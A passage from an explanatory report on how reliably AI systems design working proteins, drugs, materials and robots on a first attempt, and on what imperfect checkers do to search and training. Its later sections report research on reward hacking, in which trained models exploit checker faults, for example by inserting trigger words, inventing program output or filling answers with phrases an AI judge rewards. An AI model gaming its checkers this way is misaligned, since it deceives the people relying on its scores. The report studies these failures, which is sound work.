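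Other systems have found binders for a similar share of targets. *Drug-like antibodies with low immunogenicity in human panels designed with Latent-X2* (2025) reports binders for 9 of 18 targets, with only 4 to 24 designs of each type tested per target. *BoltzGen*, a freely available model, produced nanomolar binders for six of nine unfamiliar targets, with at most 15 nanobodies tested against each.

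Chai-2 is a specialised model, but general-purpose AI agents can now run such programs themselves. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, gave two of Anthropic's models a 16,000-word guide to protein design, but no advice on where a protein should attach to any target or what shape it should have. The agents worked for 24 to 48 hours at a time and delivered 30 ranked designs per target. Two outside laboratories made every design without knowing its rank or which model had produced it. One of the 16 targets clumped and gave no usable measurements. Of the 1,320 designs for the other 15 targets, 354 bound.

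Open competitions on six of these targets give a rough human baseline. Of Claude's 90 designs for the protein RBX1, 28 bound, compared with 9 of 245 competition entries. On two of the six targets, Claude's binding rate was indistinguishable from the competitors'. The comparison somewhat favours Claude, because its reading list included reports from four of the competitions.

Success rates varied widely across three results from the autumn of 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *19个项目18个成功，6个GPCR靶点全获命中！国产AI制药再破技术天花板* (2026) describes 19 projects in which a system called MMDesign designed nanobodies and ring-shaped peptides. *ProteoCraft* (2026) tested miniproteins against PD-L1, a common cancer-drug target, and nanobodies against IFNAR2, an immune receptor. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) targeted GM2A, for which an earlier batch of 30 designs had produced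 nothing.

| Designs | Tested per target | Designs that bound | Targets or projects with a binder | What counted as a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai Discovery, antibody fragments | up to 20 of each type | 109 of 701 (16%) | 26 of 52 | signal over three times the background |
| Chai Discovery, miniproteins | 20–25 | 75 of 111 (68%) | 5 of 5 | same |
| Shanehsazzadeh, miniproteins | 30–150 | 354 of 1,320 (27%) | 14 of 15 | signal that rose with concentration, at one or both laboratories |
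| MMDesign, nanobodies and peptides | 9–50 | 139 of 453 (31%) | 18 of 19 | confirmed binding |
| *ProteoCraft*, PD-L1 miniproteins | 35 | 29 of 35 (83%) | 1 of 1 | criteria specific to the test |
| *ProteoCraft*, IFNAR2 nanobodies | 9 | 4 of 9 (44%) | 1 of 1 | criteria specific to the test |
| *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language*, GM2A | 89 | 6 of 89 (7%) | 1 of 1 | binding tighter than 1 micromolar |

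Readers can't use the table to rank the systems, because the targets, types of protein and definitions of the success rate differ. Antibodies attach with flexible loops whose shape is hard to predict, which probably explains much of the gap between Chai-2's two rows. The GM2A rate would be 10% instead of 7% if it included three more designs that the testing laboratory classified as binders. The IFNAR2 figure leaves out designs that the laboratory couldn't produce enough of. Shanehsazzadeh counted such designs as failures unless a second laboratory produced them and saw binding.

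Success rates are still rising. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, reached nearly 50% across 12 targets, and puts the typical rate in the field at 10–15%. The earlier study tested more targets, so the two studies' rates aren't strictly comparable, but the newer set included at least one hard target: only 1 of 30 earlier designs had bound the enzyme 15-PGDH.

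### A batch can succeed when most designs fail

If each design works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one hit among *n* designs is

P(at least one hit) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each design independently has a 15% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 20 works is 1 − 0.85²⁰, or 96%. A drug company can be satisfied with that, because it needs only one good molecule and can discard the rest. But first-attempt success concerns a single design, so 15% is the figure to compare with the first-attempt success rate of a robot or a rocket.

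The 96% is also too optimistic, because hits cluster by target. Chai-2 was tested with an average of about 13 designs per target. If each design had succeeded or failed independently, nearly 90% of targets should have had a hit, but only half did. All 15 nanobodies designed for one target bound, and 26 targets had no binders. As an extreme example, suppose a model can't design binders for half of all targets, and its designs work 30% of the time on the rest. The average success rate is still 15%, but a batch of 20 almost always contains a binder for the targets the model can handle and never does for the others, so it finds a binder half the time. After five failures on one target, the chance that the sixth design works would fall from 15% to about 4%.

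Some targets are harder to bind than others. In Shanehsazzadeh's study, 72 of 90 designs bound the receptor TREM2, but none of 90 bound the bacterial maltose-binding protein. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) attributes this failure to the protein's smooth, water-loving surface, which gives a binder few places to attach.

Designs for the same target are also often variations on one idea. Twelve of 150 designs bound TNFα, an inflammation protein that several earlier design efforts had failed to bind. The 150 designs used 92 basic shapes, but all twelve binders came from four of them, and eight were versions of the same shape. A batch of 30 designs may therefore provide far fewer than 30 independent chances of success.

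The designs for a target also share a checker, so one error can affect the whole batch, as the wrong pin strength did with the toy robots. In Shanehsazzadeh's study, the structure-prediction scores helped separate good designs from bad ones for a given target, but did little to predict which targets would fail. The three worst targets had median scores between 0.68 and 0.70, only slightly below the 0.72 for two targets on which many designs worked.

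Claude's rankings come closest to giving a first-attempt rate in this field, because each list named one design as the best before anyone made it. That design bound in 20 of 41 lists (49%), and at least one of the top five bound in 27 (66%). The formula for independent designs with the same hit rate predicts a binder in about 94% of lists, so testing four extra designs helped much less than it predicts.

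Only the first batch of designs tests whether AI can succeed in one attempt, because later batches can use earlier results. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), AI agents designed short strands of DNA to bind two proteins. None of the first 167 strands for thrombin, a blood-clotting protein, worked, because the designed part stuck to standard pieces at the ends of the strand. The hit rate rose to 26% in the second round and 42% in the third. For the other protein, myoglobin, the hit rates in the three rounds were 10%, 4% and 34%. The rate fell in the second round when the researchers began to exclude strands that stuck to the test materials, so some of the first-round hits may have been false. As with the toy robots at MIT, much of the eventual success depended on information from earlier failures.

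### From binding to a working medicine

Success rates fall quickly as the required binding gets tighter. In Shanehsazzadeh's study, 27% of designs bound at all, 15% bound more tightly than 100 nanomolar, 7% more tightly than 10, and 3% more tightly than 1. Some of the tightest values may overstate how strongly a single copy of the design binds, because a target made of several identical units can attach to more than one copy at once.

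A useful protein must also fold properly and stay dissolved. *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success* collected 614 designs from 11 studies and found that 269 (44%) could be produced, stayed dissolved as single molecules and had the intended type of structure. Most of the failures clumped together or didn't dissolve. The success rate depended heavily on the intended shape, from 88% for one family of shapes to 21% for another.

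Newer antibody designs do well on such practical properties. *Drug-like antibody design against challenging targets with atomic precision*, a follow-up on Chai-2, reports that more than 86% of its full-length antibodies were comparable to existing medicines on them. The Latent-X2 designs also provoked little immune response in laboratory tests on samples from human donors. This result removes one common reason for failure but doesn't show that the molecules are safe in patients.

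Binding doesn't guarantee a useful effect either, since a protein can attach to its target without blocking it. Shanehsazzadeh didn't test any designs for function. Absci's *Introducing Origin-1* describes an antibody whose original design bound its target, an immune protein called IL36RA, but the antibody blocked IL36RA only after further AI-guided changes had made it bind up to 68 times more tightly.

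Researchers know less about how to design proteins for function than for binding. *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimaeric antigen receptors* assessed 1,758 designed binders for use in engineered immune cells, where the binder steers the cell towards its target. The paper found few earlier reports on how to make designed proteins effective beyond binding. The percentages in this section can't be multiplied into an overall success rate, because they come from different molecules and most binders never reach the later tests.

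### Rentosertib's long wait for a verdict

Rentosertib shows how long the final test takes. It is an oral small-molecule drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), AI identified TNIK as the protein to block and helped create the molecule.

An early trial in China gave the AI-designed drug rentosertib or a placebo to 71 patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) for 12 weeks. Particle.news' *AI-Designed Rentosertib Improves Lung Function in Phase IIa IPF Trial* reports that the volume of air patients could forcibly breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. Several patients had liver injuries that needed monitoring. The result is encouraging, but each group was small and the disease lasts far longer than 12 weeks. In AJMC's *AI-Derived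 Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, the investigators called for longer trials with more varied patients.

Insilico's Zhavoronkov told Clinical Research News (*Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, 2026) that the company can go from nothing to a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months, but after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic". The Phase 3 trial, the large test that normally comes before approval, will compare Insilico's drug with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. Insilico announced the start of the trial in July 2026, so the full result can't come before the second half of 2027.

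Chai Discovery went from a design to a binding result in under two weeks. Clinical trials take much longer, but their results are the ones that matter to patients, and waiting for them limits how quickly anyone can learn which designs make good medicines. Even if rentosertib clearly succeeded, it would be one drug, chosen because it had done well in earlier tests, so its success would not establish a success rate for AI-designed drugs.

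### The dispute over the A-Lab's new materials

A computer can suggest a combination of elements that should form a stable crystal, but someone still has to make it and check that the product is the intended one. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) automated both steps in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. Their A-Lab at Berkeley tried to make 58 compounds that looked promising in calculations by the Materials Project and Google DeepMind. Software planned the recipes, robots carried them out, and software interpreted the results. After 17 days the team reported 41 "novel compounds".

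Leeman et al. (2024), including the chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave, re-examined the products and disagreed. They found four common faults in the analysis and concluded that "no new materials have been discovered in that work" (quoted by 404 Media). The A-Lab had identified its products by X-ray diffraction, which uses the characteristic pattern a crystal makes when it scatters X-rays. Similar crystals can give very similar patterns, so the software could mistake a known compound for a new one. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, responded with more data. According to Chemistry World, he accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

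In their 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and re-analysed the other 40 by hand. They confirmed 36 and found the evidence for the other four inconclusive. They also explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

The correction resolves much of the complaint about identification but supports much of the one about novelty. Identification matters more for first-attempt success, because a correctly predicted compound still counts if someone else has already made it. With the removed compound excluded, the A-Lab has 36 confirmed successes from 57 targets, or 63%, down from the original 71%. This isn't a pure first-attempt rate, because the laboratory used earlier results to plan later experiments. A failure also doesn't show that the predicted compound can't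 exist, since the recipe may have been wrong.

The A-Lab's reliance on software to identify its products also made its physical test less decisive than it seems. The robots made something each time, but people needed years to settle how often the software had identified it correctly. The count of 36 confirmed compounds also doesn't measure whether they are useful. A new battery material, for example, would have to store enough charge and survive repeated use.

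## What can search and training gain from a checker that makes mistakes?

Search and training can both gain a lot from an imperfect checker, but they have different limits. Search can raise the chance of success by trying more designs, but only up to a ceiling, which is low when good designs are rare. Training can get past that ceiling if the checker makes *random errors*, which vary from one judgement to the next and tend to average out. *Systematic errors*, which recur on the same kind of design, are more dangerous because training can reward the same flaw every time. The evidence comes almost entirely from mathematics and programming, where researchers can easily count a checker's mistakes.

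### Why search has a ceiling

Suppose an AI system proposes designs for one task, and a team builds the first one that the checker accepts. The chance of success depends on four numbers:

- *p* is the chance that a proposed design works.
- *τ* (the Greek letter tau) is the chance that the checker accepts a working design.
- *f* is the chance that the checker accepts a design that doesn't work.
- *N* is the largest number of designs the system may try.

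The chance that a proposal works and passes is

a = τp

The chance that it passes at all, including false passes, is

s = τp + f(1 − p)

The checker accepts at least one of *N* proposals with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ, and an accepted design works with probability a/s. Multiplying the two gives the chance that the team builds a working design:

S_N = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves this formula for a team that picks at random among the accepted designs, which gives the same chance as picking the first. The formula assumes that the proposals for a task are independent. It is only a guide for an agent that revises its design after each simulation, because each proposal then depends on earlier ones.

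More tries push the second factor towards 1 but leave the first unchanged, so success can never exceed a/s. This ceiling is the real pass rate for that task. Take a checker that accepts 90% of working designs and 5% of the others (τ = 0.9, f = 0.05):

| Tries | Easier task (p = 0.2): a working design is among them | Easier task: team builds a working one | Harder task (p = 0.01): a working design is among them | Harder task: team builds a working one |
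|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 89% | 75% | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 82% | 63% | 15% |
| unlimited | 100% | 82% | 100% | 15% |

The same checker is far less useful on the harder task. After 100 tries, the team usually has at least one working design, but the checker has also accepted several bad ones, and the team can't tell them apart.

An acceptance multiplies the odds that a design works by τ/f, which is 18 here. On the easier task, the odds rise from 1:4 to 18:4, a probability of 82%. On the harder task, they rise from 1:99 to 18:99, a probability of 15%. That is a large improvement on 1%, but about five in six accepted designs would still fail when built. To reach 82% on the harder task, the checker would have to accept only 0.2% of bad designs, about a twenty-fifth of its current rate.

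RoboBuilder's real pass rate fell at the harder levels, perhaps partly because good designs are rarer there, which would lower the rate even if the simulator was equally accurate at every level.

Rejecting good designs does less harm than accepting bad ones. If *f* is zero, the ceiling is 100% however many good designs the checker rejects, and the search just takes longer. But with only one try, a checker can't raise the number of successes, since S₁ = τp is never more than *p*. In Iyengar's example from software repair, an AI judge screened an agent's single attempt at each fix, and the share of problems solved fell from 32.5% to 25.1% because the judge rejected some correct fixes. For a physical artefact, such screening might still be worthwhile if it prevents failed builds.

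### When it pays to stop searching

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) introduced the ceiling. It tested language models on short programming problems from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. The benchmarks' original tests, which miss many bugs, served as the checker, and a much larger set of tests showed which programs were correct. Many of the weaker models could not match a single try by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts, because too many of their programs that passed the checker were wrong.

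Stroebl and colleagues then assigned a penalty to each wrong program that passed the checker. Even when generating programs carried no penalty, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and for some weak models it was zero.

It can be zero because a build is worthwhile only if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. With a 15% chance of success, the team loses on average, however much it searches, if a failed build costs more than about 18% of what a working one is worth (0.154/0.846).

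The best number of designs to try is otherwise small because a design accepted after a long search is less likely to work. Suppose half of a company's tasks are like the easier one above and half are like the harder one, and nobody knows which are which. If the checker accepts the first design proposed for a task, that design works 68% of the time. If the first acceptance comes on the twentieth try, the design works only 22% of the time, because nearly all the easier tasks have produced an accepted design by then. A team could record how many designs the checker rejects before accepting one, and require more evidence after a long search.

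### Wrong answers that fool most judges

Iyengar's paper is the most recent statement of the ceiling, and it measures how large the gap can be. In one case, Llama-3-8B, now an old model, answered 128 mathematics problems 10,000 times each. At least one of its answers was correct for 98% of the problems, but the accuracy of majority voting, which picks the most common answer, stayed near 43%. When a model makes the same mistake more often than it finds the solution, majority voting picks the mistake, and adding more votes makes this more certain.

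Asking several AI judges has the same weakness. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight judges on 11,015 wrong answers to problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. A third of these answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Using the majority verdict from nine judge calls, rather than the verdict from one, raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and hardly changed the share of problems solved.

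Extra judges did help on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by about a quarter and added up to 4.8 percentage points to the success rate. Extra judges help less when they make the same mistakes, because repeated judgements remove random errors but not an error that most judges make. Running the same simulator twice usually adds nothing, and two different simulators may still contain the same wrong friction value.

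Choosing the highest-scoring design, rather than any design that passes, doesn't reliably avoid the ceiling either. Success then depends on how trustworthy the highest scores are, and the optimizer's curse inflates those scores most. On MATH-500, the answer that one combined scoring system rated highest was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with roughly 81% for the judges. On GPQA, the same system reached only about 43%, worse than a single judge call.

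### Better designers make more convincing mistakes

A checker's error rate can also depend on the designer. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval and found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A strong model's wrong programs are usually nearly right, so a small set of tests is less likely to catch them.

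Iyengar describes this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' result, but the two studies measured different things. Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of accepted programs that are wrong is higher for weak models, while Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that get accepted is higher for strong models. Both can be true. Suppose the tests accept every correct program. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its mistakes pass, about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its mistakes pass, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. The strong model is still the better choice, although the tests catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

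A team that switches to a stronger AI designer therefore can't carry over the old value of *f*. If the checker gives a score, adjusting the pass mark may be enough, but a plain pass/fail test has no mark to adjust. Iyengar compared two Llama models under 19 scoring systems and found that, with a fixed mark, the stronger model's wrong answers passed more often than the weaker model's in 16 of them. The difference disappeared when he set each model's mark so that 90% of its correct answers passed.

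Setting such a mark, or using the formula at all, requires measuring the checker's errors. Iyengar measures them on a pilot set of problems with known answers. For a physical artefact, the known answers would have to come from building designs, including some that the checker had rejected.

### Why random errors only weaken training

Random errors in a checker's verdicts can cancel out in training, because training uses many verdicts to change the model that produces the designs, whereas search uses a verdict once, to choose a design.

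In the earlier example of eight designs, the two that passed scored 0.75 above the group average and the other six scored 0.25 below it. If the checker reverses all eight verdicts, the two score 0.75 below the average and the six score 0.25 above it, so the training signal has the same size but points in the opposite direction.

Suppose this reversal happens to each group with probability *e*, and call the correct signal *A*. The average signal is then

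(1 − e) × A + e × (−A) = (1 − 2e) × A

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) calculates that 60% of the training signal remains when 20% of groups are reversed. None remains at 50%, and above that, training makes the model worse. The paper adds that the calculation isn't exact in practice, because training programs also limit how far one update can move the model.

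Most checkers accept bad designs and reject good ones at different rates. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show that random errors then shrink the average signal by a factor of 1 minus both error rates. In the symbols used for search, this is

1 − f − (1 − τ) = τ − f

For the checker with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the factor is 0.85, so training keeps most of its signal. The factor doesn't depend on *p*, so it is the same for the easier and the harder task. Search does worse on the harder task because five or six bad designs pass for every good one. But if the errors are random, the bad designs that pass have nothing in common. Each kind of bad design is rewarded only 5% of the time, compared with 90% for good designs, so training gradually favours what the good designs share.

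As the model improves, *p* rises, and so does the ceiling on search. If training lifted *p* from 0.01 to 0.2, the ceiling would rise from 15% to 82% with the same checker. Training would be slow at first, though, because at *p* = 0.01 about 92% of groups of eight designs contain no working design.

### How much noise training tolerates

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B, a fairly small language model, on MBPP programming problems, reversing the verdicts on a random share of groups, and then scored it with the true tests. With no verdicts reversed, its score, which is roughly the share of tests passed, averaged 0.890 late in training. Reversing the verdicts on up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than 0.01, and reversing 30% lowered it by 0.02. At 40% and above, performance dropped substantially.

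These small losses are uncertain. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.029 to a gain of 0.018, and the researchers used only 90 problems for scoring. Reversing results for whole groups is also the mildest form of noise, since it leaves each group's designs in order or exactly reverses them. Reversing the results of a random 10% of individual programs scrambles the order within a group, and it lowered the best score to 0.864, compared with 0.891 when 10% of whole groups were reversed.

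Real AI judges gave much more varied results. Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. The trained model's best score was 0.871 with a judge of 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and 0.704 with a judge of 4 billion. It was 0.900 with the true tests, and the model scored 0.487 before training. Each judge was used in only one run, so another run could easily give different figures, but the gap between the two judges is much larger than the gap between repeated runs with the true tests.

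The small judge accepted more than 90% of the correct programs, so its main fault was passing incorrect ones. Gupta and Joshi report a similar pattern in an experiment with random errors. When two checkers had the same τ − f, the one that mostly accepted bad answers produced a worse model than the one that mostly rejected good ones.

### Wrong answers that stay the same

Cai and colleagues propose a correction for anyone who knows the checker's error rates. Instead of scoring a verdict as 1 or 0, the training program uses

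corrected score = (verdict − f) / (τ − f)

With the example checker, a pass counts as 1.12 and a fail as −0.06, so that a working design scores 1 on average and a bad one scores 0. A second version of the correction needs only the rate at which the checker rejects good answers. Cai and colleagues estimate this rate by having a small language model re-examine some of the rejections. With real checkers for mathematics, this version raised average accuracy by about 1.4 to 2.4 points over an ordinary rule-based checker.

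Another experiment used repeatable errors. How often the checker rejected correct answers depended on their format, and it always gave the same verdict on the same answer to a given problem. The model's average score across six sets of mathematics problems fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after training with the faulty checker. With the corrections, it reached 31% to 32%. Even for the worst-affected format, τ − f was 0.35, so the simple formula predicts slower learning but not a decline.

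In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) dispute the idea that training is robust to bad data. They mainly challenge earlier experiments in which models seemed to learn almost as well from entirely wrong answer keys as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang re-checked one such key and found that about 16% of its "wrong" answers were correct. After they removed these, a model trained on the wrong answers scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on the right answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

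The damage grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5% when one answer in ten was wrong to 9.8% when all were wrong. With half the answers wrong, Cai and colleagues' second correction performed about as well as training with no correction.

Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers, argue that these results are compatible with Plesner and colleagues' because the errors differed in kind. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors at random each time a problem came up. Zhu and Kang's answer key contained one fixed wrong answer per problem, produced by a language model. Training then rewarded mistakes that the model already tended to make.

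Errors of this kind are common in real data. Zhu and Kang examined 600 training questions that ask for a database query and corrected 372. Five models were 5% to 12% less accurate when trained on the original set than when trained on the corrected set.

Many of the mathematics results should be read with some caution because they rely on Qwen models. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, random rewards raised a Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards helped, but one explanation is that many of the questions were already in the model's training data. An improvement on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the checker.

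### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The most direct comparison of random and systematic errors comes from Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where the right answer is always available, and built specific faults into the checker. These are the results for the model Qwen3-1.7B:

| Fault in the checker during training | Correct answers afterwards |
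|---|---|
| none | 85.6% |
| accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% |
| rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% |
| rejects right answers written in a common format | 85.2% |
| accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |
| (model before training) | 20.6% |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered performance by about three points, while accepting every near miss lowered it by 16. Rewarding a single word could destroy the model's ability altogether.

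The near misses did harm because, after about 50 steps, almost every answer was close enough to pass. The answers in a group then all received the same score, which left no training signal. Similarly, a simulator that overstates a material's strength by 10% passes brackets that are slightly too weak. Once a model can design those, training doesn't reward it for making them stronger.

The two words had different effects because they tended to accompany different kinds of answers. A model that began its answers with "Certainly" still did mostly correct arithmetic, and stopped improving only because every answer passed. A model that learned to write "python" produced computer code, didn't run it, and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues tested dozens of other phrases and found that the outcome depended mainly on how often the model already used the phrase and whether answers containing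 it were better or worse than average. Phrases that accompanied bad answers caused collapse if they were common, but rare ones mostly disappeared before the model could exploit them.

A checker's error rate before training is a poor guide to how well the trained model will perform. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models ended up worse because it pushed them towards answers that were consistently too high or consistently too low.

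Systematic rejection of good answers did much less damage. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English, so Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the arithmetic. Similarly, if a simulator crashed on one kind of wing, a model would learn to design other kinds. This is harmless unless the best wings are the kind the simulator can't handle.

### A faulty test suite that did little harm

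Egashira and colleagues planted their faults, and natural ones can be harder to exploit. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two versions of a small programming model on the same 250 problems. One was rewarded using MBPP's original tests, about three per problem, and the other using about a hundred extra tests per problem. The original tests always accept certain wrong programs, so their errors are systematic.

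The weaker tests inflated the training score by 8.4 points, but the two versions of the model differed by only 0.2 points on new problems. Based on the analysis, a true loss of more than about 0.75 points is unlikely. Zhang checked the programs that had passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones, and found that about half were wrong and the rest had failed because of problems with the extra tests. Training had therefore rewarded many real mistakes without making the model noticeably worse.

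A likely explanation is that each fault affected only one problem. A missing test for one program lets through a particular bug, and producing that bug doesn't help with the next problem. The share of false passes was the same near the start of training as later on, so the model seems to have repeated mistakes it already made rather than discovering a general way to fool the checker. The main runs lasted 400 steps, and the share didn't grow when Zhang continued training to 800. But the models were small, so larger models, or models trained for much longer, might still find one.

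Zhang could also predict which problems would produce false passes. Before training, he sampled 16 programs per problem from the model and looked for ones that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. Training later rewarded the most mistakes on the problems with many such programs.

### Rising scores and falling quality

When a model does find a general trick, its score stops reflecting its real ability. Researchers call this *reward over-optimisation*. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using models that learn from a neural network's predictions of human preferences. They found that as a model is pushed harder towards a high predicted score, its true quality first rises and then falls.

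Plesner and colleagues' run with the small judge looks like a recent example. The model's true score peaked early, then fell from 0.704 to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. They don't claim to have found a particular trick that explains this.

Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained against an AI judge whose scores were easily raised by phrases typical of careful reasoning. In the end, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. In both cases, the judge's scores alone would have suggested that training was succeeding.

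### When a model can surpass its checker

A model can become more reliable than the checker used to train it. Egashira and colleagues' model gave the right answer 82% of the time after training with a checker that accepted wrong answers half the time. This is possible when the checker favours good designs on average and its errors follow no pattern the model can use. The model learns a flaw when the checker rewards it on many tasks, the model already produces it often enough for training to reinforce it, and flawed designs are at least as easy to make as good ones.

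Physical simulators mostly make systematic errors. A model trained with the first RoboBuilder simulator, which overstated pin strength, would probably have learned to rely on weak joints in every robot it designed. This prediction is based on the arithmetic experiments, because none of the training experiments above involved a physical artefact.

Varying the uncertain numbers in a simulator from run to run might make its errors harder to exploit. When Egashira and colleagues made the "python" fault work only half the time, the model no longer exploited it. Similarly, a joint that holds only under the most generous estimate of pin strength would earn a reward in only some runs. But this works only if somebody thought to vary the relevant quantity and the range includes the true value. If the simulator leaves out an effect, every run contains the same error.

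The remaining option is to use a perfect checker occasionally. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one on every tenth training step, which largely repaired the runs that had stopped improving. The exception was the "python" run, which needed the perfect checker on every second step. Training lasted 500 steps with 256 answers per step, so the perfect checker has to judge 12,800 answers if used on every tenth step and 64,000 if used on every second. Checking that many arithmetic answers takes almost no computation. For robots, each check would be a physical test, and Nehme's team needed an estimated 240 hours to build 135 robots.

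## Can a better checker replace the physical test?

A better checker can reduce the number of physical tests, but it can't replace them all, because only physical tests show how good the checker is. Engineers can make a simulator more accurate, or choose designs that still work if the simulator is somewhat wrong, but both approaches depend on measurements of real things. A mathematical proof is more certain than a simulation, but it applies to a description of the artefact, and somebody still has to check that the description matches the artefact.

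### Making the simulator match reality

*BIFROST* (2026), a paper on moving robot controllers from simulation to the real world, distinguishes reducing the mismatch between simulation and reality from tolerating it. The simplest way to reduce the mismatch is to measure the values the simulator uses, which requires samples of the parts and tests that resemble the conditions of use. The team at MIT learned the true strength of its toy robots' friction pins this way.

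However, a measurement may not apply outside the conditions of the test. A pin may hold less after 50 insertions than when it was new, and a test of a metal sample at room temperature is a poor predictor of how the same metal will behave in a rocket engine. Size can matter too. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) gives the example of groundwater models. Researchers usually measure rock properties on a small scale, while the blocks of rock in their models can be kilometres across, and nobody knows exactly how the properties at the two scales are related.

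Some quantities are hard to measure directly, so engineers *calibrate* the simulator. They run the real artefact and adjust the simulator's numbers until it reproduces what happened. This requires an existing artefact. Even then, if different sets of numbers produce the same motion, engineers can't tell from the motion which set is right, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out.

Suppose a motor pushes a small car forward with a force of 4 newtons and friction holds it back with 1, so the net force is 3 newtons. A simulator that assumes 5 newtons for the motor and 2 for friction also gets 3, so it matches every video of the car. An AI then designs a car with two of these motors and the same friction. The simulator predicts a net force of 2 × 5 − 2 = 8 newtons, but the real force is 2 × 4 − 1 = 7, so the prediction is 14% too high.

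Oreskes and colleagues warn that errors can cancel in this way without anyone knowing. For designs like those used in the fitting, the errors still roughly cancel, so the simulator remains trustworthy even if its individual numbers are wrong. But a new kind of design combines the numbers differently and may also depend on effects that didn't matter before. RoboBuilder's fitted simulator gave the right outcome for 20 of the 22 early robots, but only 66% of the new robots it passed worked. Nehme and colleagues acknowledge that other settings might have matched their videos equally well.

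A common safeguard is to fit the simulator to some of the data and test it on the rest. According to Oreskes and colleagues, groundwater models usually fail this test, so the modellers adjust them again, which makes the test data part of the calibration. Each adjustment therefore requires new data for an independent test, and for a machine that often means building another one.

### Designing for a simulator that may be wrong

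Engineers can tolerate errors by simulating each design many times with different values for friction, motor strength and other uncertain quantities, and accepting it only if it works in most or all runs. Researchers who train robots this way call it *domain randomisation*. *Physical AI* describes an early success in which a system trained on randomly varied synthetic images could locate real objects.

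The range for each quantity must come from measurements or experience. Some programs adjust the ranges automatically during training, but only for the quantities someone chose to vary. Very wide ranges are safer but produce worse designs. If a pin might hold anything from 4 to 25 newton-millimetres, every joint has to work at 4, and the robot will be heavier than necessary if the true figure is 20. Measuring the pin narrows the range and allows a lighter robot.

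A *safety margin* protects against errors without extra simulations. Suppose a part's real strength differs from the predicted strength by a random percentage that follows a bell curve around zero. The part fails if its real strength is less than the load. The table gives the chance of failure when the typical error (the standard deviation) is 10% or 20%:

| Predicted strength divided by load | Chance of failure, typical error 10% | Chance of failure, typical error 20% |
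|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 5% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 0.04% | 5% |
| 2.0 | below 0.0001% | 0.6% |

A margin of 1.5 is therefore excellent with one simulator and mediocre with another, and an engineer can find out which one they have only by comparing its predictions with real parts. Even a generous margin won't make up for a very large simulator error. The first RoboBuilder simulator overestimated the strength of the pins more than fivefold, so a joint with a margin of 2 would still have failed. A margin also helps only with the quantity it applies to. A bracket with twice the necessary strength may not fit its bolts, and the extra metal may put it over its mass limit.

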